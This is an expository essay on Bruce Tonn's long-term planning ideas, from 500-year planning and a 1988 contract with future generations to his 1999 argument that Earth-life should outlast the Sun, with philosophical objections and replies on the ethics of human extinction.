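# Bruce Tonn's "Transcending Oblivion" and his early writing on humanity's long-term survival

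## Tonn's earlier work: planning for 500 years and a contract with future people

Bruce Tonn is an American planner who has written since the 1980s about what people alive today owe to those who will live centuries from now. His main field is futures studies, the academic study of possible, probable and desirable futures. In 1999 the journal *Futures* published his essay "Transcending Oblivion", in which, according to Invitation to ETI's *Who We Are*, he argued that the guiding vision for life from Earth should be to leave the solar system before the Sun dies. His earlier papers dealt with nearer dangers, over about 500 years. In one, from 1988, he proposed a contract between generations that would guarantee the possibility of existence to everyone who could ever exist.

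Tonn trained in civil engineering and then in urban planning. In 1988 he worked in the Energy Division of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre in Tennessee. By 2004 he held a senior research post there and was also an associate professor of planning at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville. He later taught in the university's political science department and served as a consulting editor of *Futures*, according to *Planning for the (very) long run*, a report in the Canadian magazine *Spacing* on a lecture he gave in Halifax. *Medicine, Futures, and the Prevention of Human Extinction* (Tonn and Tonn, 2025), which he wrote with the physician Christopher Tonn, lists him as president of Three3, a scientific and educational nonprofit in Knoxville.

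### Problems that take 500 years

In 1986 Tonn introduced the term "500-year planning" for the goals, practice and methods of dealing with environmental problems that pose serious long-term risks. In *Philosophical Aspects of 500-Year Planning*, Tonn (1988) describes these problems as threatening the world's societies, covering very long periods and involving large uncertainties. Five hundred years is about twenty generations. By comparison, the regional plan that Halifax adopted in 2006 covered 25 years.

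By the time of *Futures sustainability* (Tonn, 2007), Tonn had doubled his planning horizon to 1,000 years. *Futures sustainability* extends trends that look tolerable over a normal policy horizon. Oil supplies that are manageable for ten years could run out completely over a thousand. Rising seas may not be devastating within 50 years, but within 1,000 they would cover large parts of Bangladesh if nobody slows global warming. Tropical forests lose only a fraction of their area each year, but the losses accumulate. At an invented rate of half a percent a year, a forest keeps 95 percent of its area after ten years and about 8 percent after 500. In each case the damage has already begun, but too little occurs in any one year to force a decision. Tonn noted that, paradoxical as it seems, a longer view can therefore make some actions more urgent.

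Tonn later gave a partly psychological explanation for why such problems get so little attention. He and two colleagues asked almost 600 people how many years they had in mind when someone said that people should be more concerned about the future. The average answer was 14 years and the median was 10. The respondents answered online and were mostly well educated, so they do not represent humanity at large, though Tonn had expected such people to look further ahead than most. The question also measured how people understand a phrase, which is not quite the same as how much they care about the year 2500. Tonn still drew the strong conclusion that people think about the future only as far as they expect to be part of it. He suggested that human lifespans may need to reach 150 to 200 years before people can care deeply about such a distant future.

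The rest of his answer is political. In Halifax he said that politicians are too busy with staff and basic duties to think about the laws they enact, and that public debt restricts what governments can undertake. He thought planners were better placed because they are generalists and because planning is, in his view, the only established public function with a long-term focus. In 2007 he asked them for linked plans for energy, carbon, land, oceans, fresh water, hazardous waste, population and the preservation of scientific knowledge. The energy plan would have to fit the carbon plan, and where people live would depend more on the capacity of ecosystems than on historical accident. The term he introduced in 1986 is still in use. Stiefel (2025), in *500-Year Planning*, presented the idea to a workshop on natural hazards with a horizon of 2525.

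### The contract of 1988

A planner with such a horizon needs some test of whether the living are doing enough. The 1988 paper set out to supply one. (The journal, *Environment and Planning A*, dates it 1988, although the reference list of Tonn (2018), in *Philosophical, institutional, and decision making frameworks for meeting obligations to future generations*, has 1987.)

Tonn began by considering two ways to represent future people: as identifiable individuals or as groups that one can count. If we fail to meet an obligation to an identifiable individual, that particular person can complain. An obligation to a countable group applies to whoever lives in a certain place and period, such as the inhabitants of Tennessee in 2486. A planner can express this obligation as a probability of death without knowing anything else about those people.

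He then weighed utilitarianism against a social contract as the basis for planning, and chose the contract. Under classical utilitarianism, a planner chooses whatever produces the greatest total well-being. Over 500 years, that requires forecasting how many people will live and how well, and it allows one generation to suffer badly whenever others gain more. A social contract instead rests on terms that all the parties would accept. These reasons for his choice are a reconstruction, but they fit the long periods and large uncertainties that he named as difficulties.

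Tonn took his method from the American philosopher John Rawls. In Rawls's original position, people choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place they will have in it, so nobody can bend the rules to their own advantage. Tonn used this method to derive a contract with two terms. It "guarantees the possibility of existence for all potential individuals", meaning people who could come to exist, and it limits the risks that current and future populations may endure because their ancestors abused the environment. He presented the details as rational criteria for planning.

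The risk limit can be reconstructed by supposing that the veil also hides each party's date of birth. The parties then don't know whether they will bury the waste or live above it. A rational party would reject both a rule that lets early generations pass on unlimited danger and one so strict that it leaves those generations destitute. Some limit on inherited risk is the natural compromise.

The existence guarantee is harder to derive. Only someone who might never exist would ask for it, since a party who knows that she will live at some time, but not when, doesn't need it. Merely possible people therefore have to be behind the veil as well. Rawls excluded them, denying in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that the original position was an assembly of everyone who will ever live, let alone of everyone who could. Tonn and Tonn cite him for the more modest demand that a just society concern itself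 with at least the next two generations. Going from two generations to twenty extends Rawls's device, but including possible people changes it much more.

It is also unclear what possible people would choose. Rawls's parties choose cautiously, protecting whoever ends up worst off. If never existing counts as the worst position, no rule can improve it, since countless possible people never exist under any rule. If the parties try to maximise their chance of existing, they will favour an enormous population, perhaps one whose members have lives barely worth living. Tonn is unlikely to have wanted that, since his 2007 list of planning tasks includes managing population growth.

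### Testing the guarantee

The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the standard account of a further difficulty, the non-identity problem, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so a small change in when a couple conceives changes which child they have. A large policy changes when couples across a whole society conceive, and after a few generations everyone alive is someone who would not have existed under a different policy. The policy therefore seems not to harm the people who later suffer from it, because without it they would never have lived.

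In his work on risks to future generations, Kumar (2018) discusses a case of Parfit's that is close to Tonn's own field. A community chooses between two energy policies. The risky policy buries nuclear waste in ground where no earthquake will occur for some centuries, and it raises the standard of living over the next hundred years. The safe policy forgoes that gain. The community chooses the risky policy, and many centuries later an earthquake releases radiation that gives thousands of people a disease that has no effects until it kills them at about 40. Their lives were worth living, and under the safe policy other people would have lived in their place, so it is unclear whom the community harmed.

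Tonn's risk limit handles this case well if it protects populations rather than particular individuals. Suppose the contract allows inherited waste to kill at most one person in 10,000 in any generation, and the risky policy will kill one in 1,000 (both figures are invented). The policy breaks the limit whoever those people are, and nobody has to compare their lives with other lives they might have had. The victims might later be glad that the community broke the limit, since they would not otherwise have existed. But parties behind the veil do not know that they will be those victims, so they do not have this reason to waive the limit.

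The existence guarantee does worse, because whichever policy the community adopts, the people who would have lived only under the other policy will never exist. If the guarantee means that every potential individual will exist, both policies violate it, as does every other policy. If it means only that each potential individual could have existed when the community made its choice, both policies satisfy it, but so does a decision to destroy humanity next year.

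A more charitable reading, that no generation may destroy the conditions under which people can come to exist, avoids both results. This rule permits both energy policies but forbids causing human extinction. It also fits Tonn's later work. Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, names maintaining options for future generations as one of three obligations, and Tonn and Tonn list preventing extinction as a separate obligation. But on this reading, the guarantee no longer protects each of "all potential individuals", only the possibility that some people will exist.

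Even then, a generation could hand on a clean and habitable Earth but decline to have children. If "possibility" means habitable conditions, that generation would have kept the contract while humanity died out. Tonn's later position looks stricter, since Tonn and Tonn count it as an extinction risk if the global fertility rate falls below 2.1 children per woman and never recovers. They say doctors and futurists should work together on this risk.

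### Can people who never exist have a complaint?

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns denies that possible people have any claims. She uses T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, in which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Only individuals can reject a principle, and only for reasons of their own, so the general value of a universe with more happy people does not count. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) examines four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to existing people, and cause psychological trauma. She accepts only the last two.

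Her argument about births considers a principle that permits people not to create some person X. If they follow it, X never exists and bears no burden, so X has no standpoint from which to reject it. She holds that existence is a precondition of having interests, not an interest itself. It follows that an extinction that hurt and distressed nobody would wrong nobody. If she is right, Tonn's risk limit survives because it protects people who will live, but the existence guarantee fails because there is nobody who could hold it.

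The best reply comes from Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*. They draw on a late paper by Parfit, which holds that coming into existence can be good for a person without being *better* for her than never existing. People who do not create her place no burden on her, but they fail to give her a benefit, and Beard and Kaczmarek think that is enough to ground a claim. They pass over a simpler defence, which treats never existing as equal in value to a neutral life, so that failing to create a happy person harms that person. Since nearly every principle affects who will exist, somebody could then object to nearly every principle, which leads to what they call "ethical paralysis". Tonn's guarantee has the same problem if it promises existence.

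Beard and Kaczmarek support this with the case of a life so bad that it is worse than not existing. Most people, and they suspect Finneron-Burns too, would say that creating such a life wrongs the person who lives it, so the good or bad that comes with existence can matter morally. A contractualist can answer that the miserable person exists and can complain, whereas a happy person who was never created does not. The dispute depends on that difference, and their example does not remove it. Beard and Kaczmarek grant that their arguments could not force an unwilling contractualist to change position.

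Beard and Kaczmarek's view does allow a claim to existence to be weaker than an existing person's claim to be better off, though they don't say how much weight each should get. A weaker claim would suit Tonn's contract better than a guarantee. In the choice between the two energy policies, the claims of possible people roughly cancel out, because either policy leaves a vast number of them uncreated. In a choice between survival and extinction, their claims all favor survival, and how much they weigh depends on whether they can be added together. If they can, the weak claims of billions could outweigh anything the living need. If claims must be compared one at a time, as Scanlon's restriction to individual reasons suggests, a weak claim to exist loses to any serious burden on a living person.

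Jan Narveson (2011) goes further in *Duties to Future Generations*, arguing that two asymmetries between present and future people, one existential and one epistemic, make serious talk of obligations to future generations impossible. Ignorance is certainly a problem for anyone planning 500 years ahead, but setting a limit on inherited risk requires fairly little knowledge, because radiation will probably harm the people of 2486 whatever they value.

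### Institutions for future generations

In 1991 Tonn also proposed an amendment to the US Constitution that would establish a Court of Generations, and in 1996 he published "A Design for Future-Oriented Government". In 2007 he cited the court as an example of a major change that a country might try out in its existing political system. By then he thought that nobody knows which form of government best serves the distant future, so the world should treat every national government as an experiment and end it if it fails.

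This is hard to reconcile with his demand in the same article for stable governments that do not reverse long-term policy whenever power changes hands. A constitutional amendment is attractive for stability because it is hard to undo, but that also makes it a poor experiment. Tonn calculated that properly testing 100 political systems, with 100 trials of each and 300 years per trial, would take about 200 countries 15,000 years. He thought humanity had at best 1,000 years to reach sustainability before its technological civilisation collapsed, so he wanted the testing of new models to begin at once.

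## What "Transcending Oblivion" argues: life from Earth should outlast the Sun

In his 1999 essay, Tonn turned from dangers a few centuries away to the death of the Sun, which is certain but billions of years off. He argued that escaping it in time should be "a primary guiding vision" for Earth-life.

"Oblivion" is the destruction that the dying Sun will bring to Earth and the solar system. "Earth-life" covers everything that began on Earth, human and non-human, wherever it later lives. When Tonn restated the goal in 2007, he used "Homo sapiens" to include any species that evolves from humans or that humans turn themselves into. His "guiding vision" is looser than a plan and gives people a general direction against which to judge nearer-term choices. He called it "a" primary vision, which left room for others.

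Settling Mars would not achieve the goal. A Martian colony might survive a disaster on Earth, but it would orbit the same Sun, which may vaporise Mars as it swells, according to Centauri Dreams' *StarSearch* (2016). Keeping Earth habitable for longer would not be enough either, because Tonn's 2007 version requires Earth-life to have "successfully inhabited at least one new home" outside the solar system.

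### The argument and its timetable

Reconstructed with the help of the 2007 restatement, the essay's reasoning has four premises:

1. The Sun will eventually end all life on Earth.
2. The survival of Earth-life is worth aiming at.
3. Earth-life can outlast the Sun only by leaving the solar system.
4. What people do now could prevent that departure, or delay it by many millions of years.

If all four claims are true, people have a reason to adopt departure as a long-term aim and to avoid making it impossible. The moral argument depends mostly on the claim that Earth-life's survival is worth aiming at, which Tonn seems to have treated as a starting point. Three years later, in *Distant futures and the environment*, Tonn (2002) assumed an obligation to maintain Earth-life even after Earth becomes uninhabitable.

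The astronomy supports the first premise, but life on Earth will end long before the Sun does. According to Centauri Dreams, the Sun has brightened by 30 percent since it formed 4.6 billion years ago and will brighten by another 10 percent over the next billion years. That will be enough to move Earth out of the habitable zone, the range of distances at which a planet can keep liquid water on its surface. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, gives these dates:

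| Time from now | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1 billion years | The brighter Sun ends life on Earth's surface |
| About 1.45 billion years | Plate tectonics stops as Earth's interior cools |
| About 5 billion years | The Sun runs out of hydrogen in its core and starts to become a red giant |
| About 8 billion years | The Sun reaches its greatest size and probably engulfs Earth |
| Later | The Sun shrinks to a white dwarf, too faint to support life at Earth's present distance |

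The first date is uncertain. In Harry's own simulation, Earth stays in the habitable zone for another 1.7 billion years. Whether the Sun will engulf Earth is also uncertain, because models disagree about how far the Sun will swell and because Earth's orbit will widen as the Sun loses mass. Engulfment hardly matters for life, since the Sun will by then be more than 2,000 times as bright as it is today. The Sun will swell and fade without exploding, although Tonn wrote in 2007 of its "explosive death".

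### No urgency, but cause for worry

Tonn said that there is no urgency about leaving, but that today's behaviour may prevent life from Earth from ever leaving. These claims are consistent because the journey can wait far longer than the work of preserving the ability to make it. In 2007 Tonn estimated that finding a new home with probes would take between several thousand and hundreds of thousands of years, and that settling it could take thousands more. Even half a million years is only 0.05 percent of a billion years.

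Humanity could lose the ability to leave Earth long before the Sun dies, since Tonn gave technological civilisation at most 1,000 years to become sustainable. He compared the danger to eating one's seed corn. In one of his scenarios, a handful of people live in relative bliss on an Earth rich in species but can never leave, because earlier generations used up the concentrated fuels or a series of catastrophes destroyed the scientific knowledge.

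Delay by itself is a much smaller problem than permanent loss. Ten million years is about 1 percent of the time left before Earth becomes too hot, and after a delay of 100 million years Earth-life would still have nine tenths of that time. But a delay that long would probably follow a collapse so complete that a new intelligent species would have to evolve, which might never happen.

People can safely delay the journey only if they first reduce the risk of permanently losing the ability to leave, and keep it low. Suppose that each century carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a loss (an invented figure). The chance of still being able to leave is 99 percent after 1,000 years, 37 percent after 100,000 years and about 1 in 22,000 after a million. Baum (2016), in *The Ethics of Outer Space*, cites Tonn's essay and sets similar priorities, calling for more effort now on preventing catastrophes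 that would end civilisation and less on colonising space, which later generations can do if they exist.

### Could Earth-life stay?

A brighter Sun would not necessarily force people to leave Earth. The simplest remedy in Scientific American's *What Will We Do When the Sun Gets Too Hot* is to spray reflective particles into the stratosphere. The particles would have to block about 9 percent of sunlight to cancel out a 10 percent increase in brightness. This would not help once the Sun became a red giant, and in the article civilisation moves further out in the solar system at that stage.

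Harry's paper, from July 2026, is a more serious challenge to Tonn because it describes how Earth might stay habitable after the Sun has died. A sunshade would block the Sun completely. Fusion reactors floating in Jupiter's atmosphere would power lasers to replace sunlight on Earth, and the giant planets hold enough hydrogen and helium to fuel them for 9.1 quadrillion years. A stream of oxygen from Jupiter, passing close to Earth for 100 million years, would widen Earth's orbit by a fifth so that the Sun does not engulf it. Ten facilities would together sink 8.2 tonnes of antimatter a year towards the core to replace the heat that drives plate tectonics. Harry adds safeguards against water loss, changes in Earth's tilt and rotation, collisions, and dangers from outside the solar system such as passing stars.

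Harry thinks lighting Earth artificially would be easier than migrating to another star. Carrying ten billion people there at a tenth of the speed of light, and stopping them on arrival, would take about 10³¹ joules. Lighting Earth for ten billion years would take 5.4 × 10³⁴ joules, more than 5,000 times as much, but the power needed at any one time would be far lower.

The comparison is less damaging to Tonn than it seems, because his goal does not require moving ten billion people. Under Harry's assumptions about ship mass, moving 10,000 settlers would take about 10²⁵ joules, or roughly two years of the artificial sun's output. Harry's doubts about the journey and the destination are harder to answer. A ship would have to keep a small biosphere running for centuries or millennia, and few planets may have Earth's combination of a stable star, a large moon, a magnetic field and plate tectonics.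 In 2007 Tonn himself noted that none of the planets then known outside the solar system seemed even remotely habitable. Baum cites a 2013 estimate that 22 percent of Sun-like stars have an Earth-like planet, but such estimates are based on a planet's size and the light it receives, far fewer conditions than Harry requires.

Staying has its own weakness, because everything would depend on one system. Harry says a failure of the sunshade would kill the biosphere within hours, and he assumes that engineers could maintain the safeguards over very long periods. If the chance of an irreparable failure were one in a billion each year, the system would last a billion years on average, a tiny fraction of the time it has fuel for. Settlements around several stars would be unlikely to fail together. Harry objects that separated settlements might become enemies, and he thinks this danger is greater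 than the astronomical ones because nobody can predict how civilisations will develop. But that unpredictability seems at least as good a reason not to rely on a single civilisation.

Milan Ćirković had taken the opposite side in a 2019 paper, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. "Only" now looks too strong, and so does Tonn's premise that survival requires leaving, though leaving is still a sensible hedge. Most of what Tonn asks of people alive today doesn't depend on whether that premise is right, because those who stayed would need science, energy and industry as much as those who left.

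### Genes, myths and motivation

Tonn described his goal as consistent with genetic imperatives for survival and with psychological archetypes, myths and motivations. In 2007 he cited Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* for the genetic disposition and the "journey archetype", one of the patterns Carl Jung believed all humans share, for the psychological one.

This fails as an argument that people *ought* to adopt the goal. Tonn also lists a willingness to kill each other in large numbers among our species' traits, and nobody would defend that by pointing to its origins. Dawkins's work also fits the argument poorly, because he argued that natural selection favours genes that spread copies of themselves and rejected the idea that organisms act for the good of their species, let alone of all life. And not all myths about journeys favour emigration, since Odysseus spends ten years trying to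 get home.

"Consistent" may mean only that people could come to care about the goal. Tonn developed this idea in 2007 under the name "universal belongingness", a sense of being part of all Earth-life, past and future, which he thought would satisfy deep needs for responsibility and achievement. He saw no fundamental psychological barrier to it, but his own survey, in which people took "the future" to mean about 14 years, is poor support for that view. By 2025 Tonn and Tonn conceded that most people find futures more than a few years away too abstract to imagine, and that many become anxious when asked to think about their own death or humanity's. They advise futurists to talk to the public about children, grandchildren and later descendants. This is probably good advice, but it suggests that talking about the death of the Sun is a weak way to motivate people.

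### A duty to Earth-life and its cost to individuals

Tonn also claimed that the goal overcomes several ethical problems about future generations. One of these is probably the non-identity problem, which is that a policy that changes who is born cannot easily be worse for the people born because of it. The policy might still be worse for Earth-life, which remains the same continuing thing whichever people belong to it. If our duty is to Earth-life, a policy that leads to its destruction wrongs something that would otherwise have continued, and nobody has to identify a human victim.

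This works for extinction but not for smaller harms. In Parfit's example, buried nuclear waste kills thousands of people centuries later. Earth-life survives under either energy policy, so the goal provides no objection to the risky policy unless the deaths reduce Earth-life's chance of leaving the solar system. Tonn's 1988 limit on inherited risk does provide one. He would need to keep that limit alongside the new goal, but the goal by itself gives him no reason to. In 2007 he wrote that humans serve Earth-life and that the collective journey takes precedence over the individual one. Without a separate protection for individuals, that view could justify sacrificing many people for a small improvement in Earth-life's odds of survival.

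Partridge (2002) suggests a solution that assumes less. He was replying to Thomas Schwartz, who used the non-identity problem to argue that we owe distant generations nothing. Partridge accepts that the argument is essentially valid, but thinks its conclusion is so absurd that we should reject one of its premises. This is the "person-affecting principle", roughly the view that an act is wrong only if it is worse for somebody. If we reject it, we can condemn both extinction and the buried waste without treating Earth-life as a being with interests of its own. Baum doubts that anything without experiences has such interests, since ecosystems "cannot enjoy their own existence".

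It is also unclear how much of Earth-life has to survive. A capsule of bacteria that took hold on a distant planet would meet the literal goal. Tonn would surely want more, and his 2007 principles list human survival separately. But his main reason for wanting humans to survive is that only an intelligent species can get life off Earth, and that reason would no longer apply once the bacteria had arrived. A writer in Physics Today asks which species would go, and whether a decree, a lottery or a vote would decide. Tonn's remark that Earth-life needs other Earth-life for support partly answers this, because settlers would have to take working ecosystems with them, but it does not help to decide which people would go or what anyone would owe to those who stay.

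### Environmental protection, consumption and indicators

The goal supports environmental protection, because Earth has to sustain a technological civilisation for at least tens of thousands of years before life moves elsewhere. In 2007 Tonn therefore made protecting Earth's biodiversity his most important principle. He wanted ecosystems to keep functioning, but thought that preserving every existing species was impossible and might hinder adaptation. The goal therefore gives no reason to protect a rare orchid that contributes nothing to its ecosystem. It also gives no reason to protect any life that settlers might find elsewhere, because only life from Earth counts. Baum discusses an ethics that values flourishing ecosystems wherever they are, under which settlers may harm native life only if total flourishing increases.

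Tonn thought his goal was inconsistent with growing consumerism and individualism. He later asked what a 10,000 percent increase in gross national product could mean except that "we have completely lost our minds". At 2 percent growth a year, an economy would grow that much in about 233 years. His case is strong where growth means using more fuel and material, but an economy can also grow by producing things that people value more and that use less of both. The technological base he wants to preserve began, by his own account, with the Industrial Revolution, which also created mass consumption. A low-consumption society might be better at conserving that base than at extending it to interstellar travel. Tonn proposed redirecting work and imagined at least 20 percent of the American workforce directly supporting long-term survival.

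The 1999 essay proposed new indicators of progress towards leaving and of risks to that goal. Plausible measures of progress would be the number of nearby planets surveyed in detail, how long a sealed habitat has kept people alive, and the remaining stock of concentrated energy. But in 2007 Tonn argued that any replacement for gross national product should be closely tied to tools that governments can use. The energy stock meets this test, because governments can tax or ration fuel. It is much less clear what a finance ministry should do if the number of surveyed planets stops rising.

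Risk is harder to measure. Tonn suggested, as an illustration, that people devote more resources to survival whenever the risk of human extinction exceeds one in 10 billion. In 2009 Tonn set a far lower limit on acceptable risk, 10⁻²⁰. Nobody can measure probabilities like these, and a later paper from Oak Ridge, *Preventing the Next Mass Extinction*, says that much work remains before anyone can estimate them. Yet it also concludes that the world currently meets the standard for human extinction risk, "by chance, not by design", and it is hard to see how anyone could know that without the estimates.

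### Stoner's case against prolonging the species

Everything so far assumes that humans should try to last. Stoner (2024), in *Against the Supposed Obligation to Prolong the Human Species*, argues that humans should prefer to go extinct sooner rather than later. He criticises a common argument for colonising Mars, which starts from a duty to make the human species last as long as possible.

Stoner imagines an explorer, Bea, who is permanently stranded on a planet with a thriving ecosystem. Its most advanced inhabitants, the Rock Lobsters, are gentle, intelligent creatures who make sand paintings and tend her wounds. Bea discovers that her brain waves are killing almost everything there. If she lives, thousands of species will be extinct within a decade. After failing to find a technical solution, she stops eating and dies. Stoner thinks her choice is right and coherent, and that it doesn't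 express hatred for humanity. He argues that humans should make the same choice, because they too destroy ecosystems they value, without malice, and expect to continue. The sacrifice would be smaller than Bea's, he argues, because humans would only need to stop having children.

An obvious objection is that humans, unlike Bea, could learn to live without doing much harm. Stoner doubts it, because humans seem to have wiped out large animals almost everywhere they arrived, long before industry or capitalism. But he also offers a version in which Bea could change her thought patterns and would merely dislike doing so. In that case, he argues, she must either change or die, and may not continue the destruction while hoping to become a better person one day.

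Tonn partly agrees. In 2007 he wrote that if humans cannot change their behaviour, it would be better for Earth-life if they died out soon and left room for another intelligent species. He disagrees with Stoner about the odds. Let *p* be the chance that humans avoid extinction and get Earth-life out of the solar system, *q* the chance that new intelligent life evolves if humans disappear, and *r* the chance that this new species succeeds. Early extinction gives Earth-life better odds only if *q* × *r* is greater than *p*. If humans have a 10 percent chance and new intelligence has a 20 percent chance of evolving, the new species would need a better than 50 percent chance of success. Tonn saw no reason to expect it to do so much better than us, and if *r* equals *p*, the odds are always better with humans, since *q* is less than 1.

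If anything, the calculation is biased against humans, because it ignores the possibility that another species still gets a chance if they fail. Its weak point is the assumption that *r* is about equal to *p*. If people keep damaging the planet for centuries after they understand what they are doing, that is evidence that *p* is low, but it is not much evidence about *r*.

Stoner could also reject the comparison because it counts only whether some life from Earth eventually escapes. He cares about the elephants and whales that humans are destroying now. A defender of Tonn can reply that without humans, or some other intelligent species, those animals' descendants will all die when the Sun grows too hot. If Bea's planet faced the same fate and only she could move its inhabitants, her death would save the Rock Lobsters for a while but doom their descendants. But if she lived, there would soon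 be no Rock Lobsters left to move. The reply therefore succeeds only if humans first stop the destruction, and Stoner likewise demands that Bea stop hers if she can change.

Another answer, which does not depend on rescuing anyone, comes from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. He suggested that early human extinction would be unfortunate because it would leave important business undone, and *Unfinished Business* develops this idea. Getting life from Earth to another star could count as such business. But Bea presumably had unfinished research too, and few people would think it entitled her to kill the Rock Lobsters.

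## From outlasting the Sun to a duty to prevent human extinction

Stoner asks humans to die out for the sake of other species. In his 2002 paper, *Distant futures and the environment*, Tonn had argued that life on Earth cannot do without humans in the long run, and that humans must therefore prevent other species from dying out en masse. He meant the paper as a guide to environmental policy and used a real region, the Southern Appalachians, as his example. The argument runs as follows:

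1. Humans have an obligation to maintain Earth-life into the distant future, even after Earth becomes uninhabitable.
2. Maintaining it that long takes intelligence.
3. At present, only humans possibly have enough intelligence.
4. If humans die out, evolution will probably not produce another species that has enough.
5. A catastrophic die-off of species would lead to human extinction.
6. People must therefore prevent such a die-off.

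The die-off matters here mainly because it would remove humans. Life has survived five mass extinctions without any foresight, including the worst, about 250 million years ago, when roughly 96 percent of species disappeared. It might also recover from a sixth, which would be enough if life only had to last as long as Earth stays habitable. But if no other intelligent species evolved, life would still end when the Sun grew too hot.

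None of the first four steps is specifically about the environment. They give people just as much reason to prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic that would kill everyone. If the claim about species loss were false, there would still be a general duty to prevent human extinction, but Tonn could no longer use that duty to argue for protecting forests.

### Would intelligence evolve again?

In 2007 Tonn cited the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who thought the evolution of intelligent life was a random and rather unlikely event. The physicist Brandon Carter had reached a similar view in 1983 from the timing alone. Mills, Macalady and colleagues set out his reasoning before criticising it in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024). Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life of 10 billion years. If intelligence usually evolved much faster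 than that, humans should find themselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, it will arise on very few planets, and late on most of those. Carter concluded that human evolution had included one or more "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the time available.

Later writers usually name five candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The number that evolution would have to repeat depends on what survives. Tonn imagined a restart from bacteria, which would mean repeating the last three. The five candidates were on average 0.84 billion years apart, so three more at that pace would take about 2.5 billion years, but Earth's biosphere has only 1 to 1.9 billion years left. On Carter's model, even the 2.5-billion-year estimate is too short, because the pace is unusually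 fast on a planet where intelligence did evolve.

But a die-off that killed humans could leave more than bacteria alive, as all five mass extinctions did. If mammals or birds survived, only the step to human-like intelligence would remain. If that step takes 10 billion years on average (an invented figure), the chance of it happening within the next billion years is about 10 percent, which is low but not negligible.

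Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. They propose that early Earth could not support complex cells, animals or humans, and that each appeared once the environment allowed it. A trait that only one lineage has today is not necessarily improbable, since other lineages may have had it and died out. If Mills and colleagues are right, a new intelligent species might evolve fairly soon in geological terms, provided the oxygen and climate it needed survived the catastrophe. They offer their account as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted Carter.

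The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris is more optimistic. According to Big Think, he thinks evolution tends to reach human-level intelligence by different routes and might well do so again. The philosopher Toby Ord, in the same article, calls this "a much smaller chance than people imagine". The record so far supports Ord. Eyes that form images evolved perhaps 40 times, whereas only one species has built a technological civilisation. Mussini (2023), in *Children of time*, notes that researchers often treat human-like intelligence as a one-off, unlikely to recur even where complex brains already exist. Still, one case is very weak evidence of how likely intelligence is to evolve, particularly since any species able to ask the question must come from a planet where it evolved at least once.

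Tonn's low estimate of the odds of a second chance is therefore reasonable. But his argument depends only on a replacement being uncertain, as does his 2007 comparison of humans with a successor. The exact odds matter more for deciding how much people should give up to avoid extinction.

### Would a mass die-off kill everyone?

In 2007 Tonn explained how species loss might spread. Species in an ecosystem depend on each other for food and by-products such as oxygen and carbon dioxide. If too many disappear, the nutrient cycles that support the rest break down and the ecosystem collapses. If enough ecosystems collapse, the damage could reach the global nutrient cycles and could cause a catastrophic extinction.

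Past mass extinctions only partly support this. Tonn attributes the one 250 million years ago to climate change and a fall in oxygen, and the one that ended the dinosaurs to an asteroid. Either cause would kill people directly as well as killing other species, so these cases do not show that the loss of other species would itself cause human extinction. The difference matters for policy because protecting the Appalachian forests would not prevent an asteroid impact.

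Unlike most large animals, humans also live mostly on a few crops and livestock breeds, which they can store, move and protect. They still need pollinators, soil organisms and a tolerable climate. Losing these could starve billions of people, but it seems much less likely to kill the last few thousand in every part of the world.

By 2007 Tonn had come to agree. He thought that probably few if any of the threats he had listed could cause human extinction by themselves, and that the real danger was an unlikely sequence of them. Tonn and MacGregor took the same view in *Are we doomed?* (2009), their introduction to a special issue of *Futures* on extinction. On this view, a mass die-off is one possible link in a chain that might also include famine, war and disease. This claim is more believable than the one from 2002, but it supports a weaker conclusion. People would have a strong reason to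 prevent a die-off, but they would have to weigh doing so against cheaper ways to break the chain.

Whether the premise is true also depends on what "catastrophic" means. If it means a die-off bad enough to kill humans, the premise is true by definition, and the open question is how many species the world can lose before that point. If it means losing, say, three quarters of all species, the premise might well be false.

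*Preventing the Next Mass Extinction* raises a further difficulty. It finds that the world meets its standard for human extinction but is nowhere near meeting its standards for species loss. If a catastrophic die-off would certainly kill everyone, the risk of human extinction must be at least as high as the risk of such a die-off. The two findings fit together easily only if the unmet standards concern smaller losses that humans would survive, and the 2002 argument gives no reason to prevent those.

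### If another species could do the job

In the 2002 argument, as in 2007, human survival is a means to the survival of Earth-life. If a second species on Earth were just as able to take life to another star, human extinction would leave Earth-life without a backup but would no longer be a likely disaster. If the other species were clearly better able to do this and humans were in its way, the argument would favour the other species.

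Few people would accept that humans should then die out. Most would say that killing everyone is wrong because of what it does to the people killed, and many would add that human life is worth continuing for its own sake. Tonn could accept both reasons, but he would have to add them to his argument, because neither follows from a duty to Earth-life.

In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, which cites Tonn's 2002 paper, Baum and Owe (2022) pose the problem in its most general form, asking whether people should let something replace humans if it were superior in every morally relevant respect but all humans would die. They propose a compromise in which Earth and some region around it are kept for humans and other existing life, and the rest of the reachable universe is turned into whatever has the most moral value. Whether Tonn could accept this depends on the size of the region. If it ended at the edge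 of the solar system, Earth-life could never settle around another star. Baum and Owe also consider reserving the whole Milky Way, which would leave Earth-life billions of stars to choose from.

### How low the risk has to be

As an illustration that is not Tonn's own, suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, every year. It survives one year with probability 1 − *r*, and *T* years in a row with probability (1 − *r*)^*T*. For small risks this is very close to e^(−*rT*), so the chance of survival depends on the yearly risk multiplied by the number of years.

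| Yearly risk of extinction | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | A million years | A billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 37% | almost 0 |
| 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 billion (10⁻¹¹) | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99% |

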